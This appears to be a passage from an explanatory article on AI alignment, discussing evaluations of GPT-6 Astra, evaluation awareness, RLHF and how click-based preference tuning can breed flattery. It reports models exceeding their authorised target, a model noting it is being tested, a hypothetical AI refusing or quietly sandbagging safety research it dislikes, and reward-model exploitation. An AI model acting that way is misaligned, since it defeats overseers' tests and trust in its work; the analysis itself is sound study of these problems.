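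Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing one. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra with a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But according to the newsletter Transformer, references to being tested also appeared much more often in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, concluded that this limited what its own tests could show. Ngo and colleagues had warned that a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

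### A model that holds back

OpenAI had advertised GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", according to Transformer's headline. But tests of scope and honesty measure what a model does, while Christiano's sense of alignment concerns what it is trying to do. As a hypothetical example, an AI system that helps with safety research might have learned to avoid work that looks harmful, such as teaching models to evade monitors. It could refuse openly, or it could do worse work than it is able to without saying so.

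A system that said nothing would be like an assistant who disapproves of a trip and quietly books the wrong train. It might be following something like the "harmless" part of HHH while breaking the "honest" part.

Such a system would also be a problem for the plan Leike described, in which AI systems eventually do much of the alignment research. A supervisor who saw only a weak result would have trouble telling whether the system was reluctant or lacked the skill.

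Even if the supervisor could prove that the system was holding back, that wouldn't show that it had a hidden long-term goal. It also wouldn't show that RLHF had taught the system to hold back, because reinforcement learning now includes much more than human feedback.

### Who could have been misled by a tutorial

Popular explanations are hard to blame for what happened with GPT-4o or GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's researchers had seen a model exploit its reward model in 2020, years before most tutorials appeared, and the company's rules discouraged the flattery that users' clicks rewarded. Its specialists chose the rewards, designed the tests and decided what to release. They needed better measurements and, in GPT-4o's case, more willingness to act on their testers' doubts, neither of which would have come from a clearer definition of alignment in a course for engineers.

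Many people who fine-tune open models learned RLHF from public material. Lambert recalls that after ChatGPT many companies doubted that they needed RLHF, and that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" became a common phrase, which he thinks is still influential. In that phrase, alignment can only mean making a model behave like a decent assistant. He also thinks casual readers took the wrong lesson from LIMA, a project that tuned a model on 1,000 examples. He argues that post-training can do far more than adjust style, since a base model can learn to reason step by step through reinforcement learning on maths problems, and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests.

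The popularity of that phrase is some of the best evidence that an idea about alignment affected what developers did, though the evidence relies on one participant's memory. Cost may also explain the phrase's popularity. Lambert estimates that preference data costs $100,000 to $1 million, and a group that couldn't afford it had good reason to like a slogan that implied it was unnecessary.

Application builders who hadn't read about the GPT-4o mistake could repeat it. A company with a chatbot and a thumbs-up button can turn its users' clicks into pairs of better and worse answers, run DPO with a free library and see the score improve. Someone who learned from a 2023 course that a higher reward means a more aligned model would see no reason to stop. A small company may also have no expert testers like those at OpenAI who noticed that something was off.
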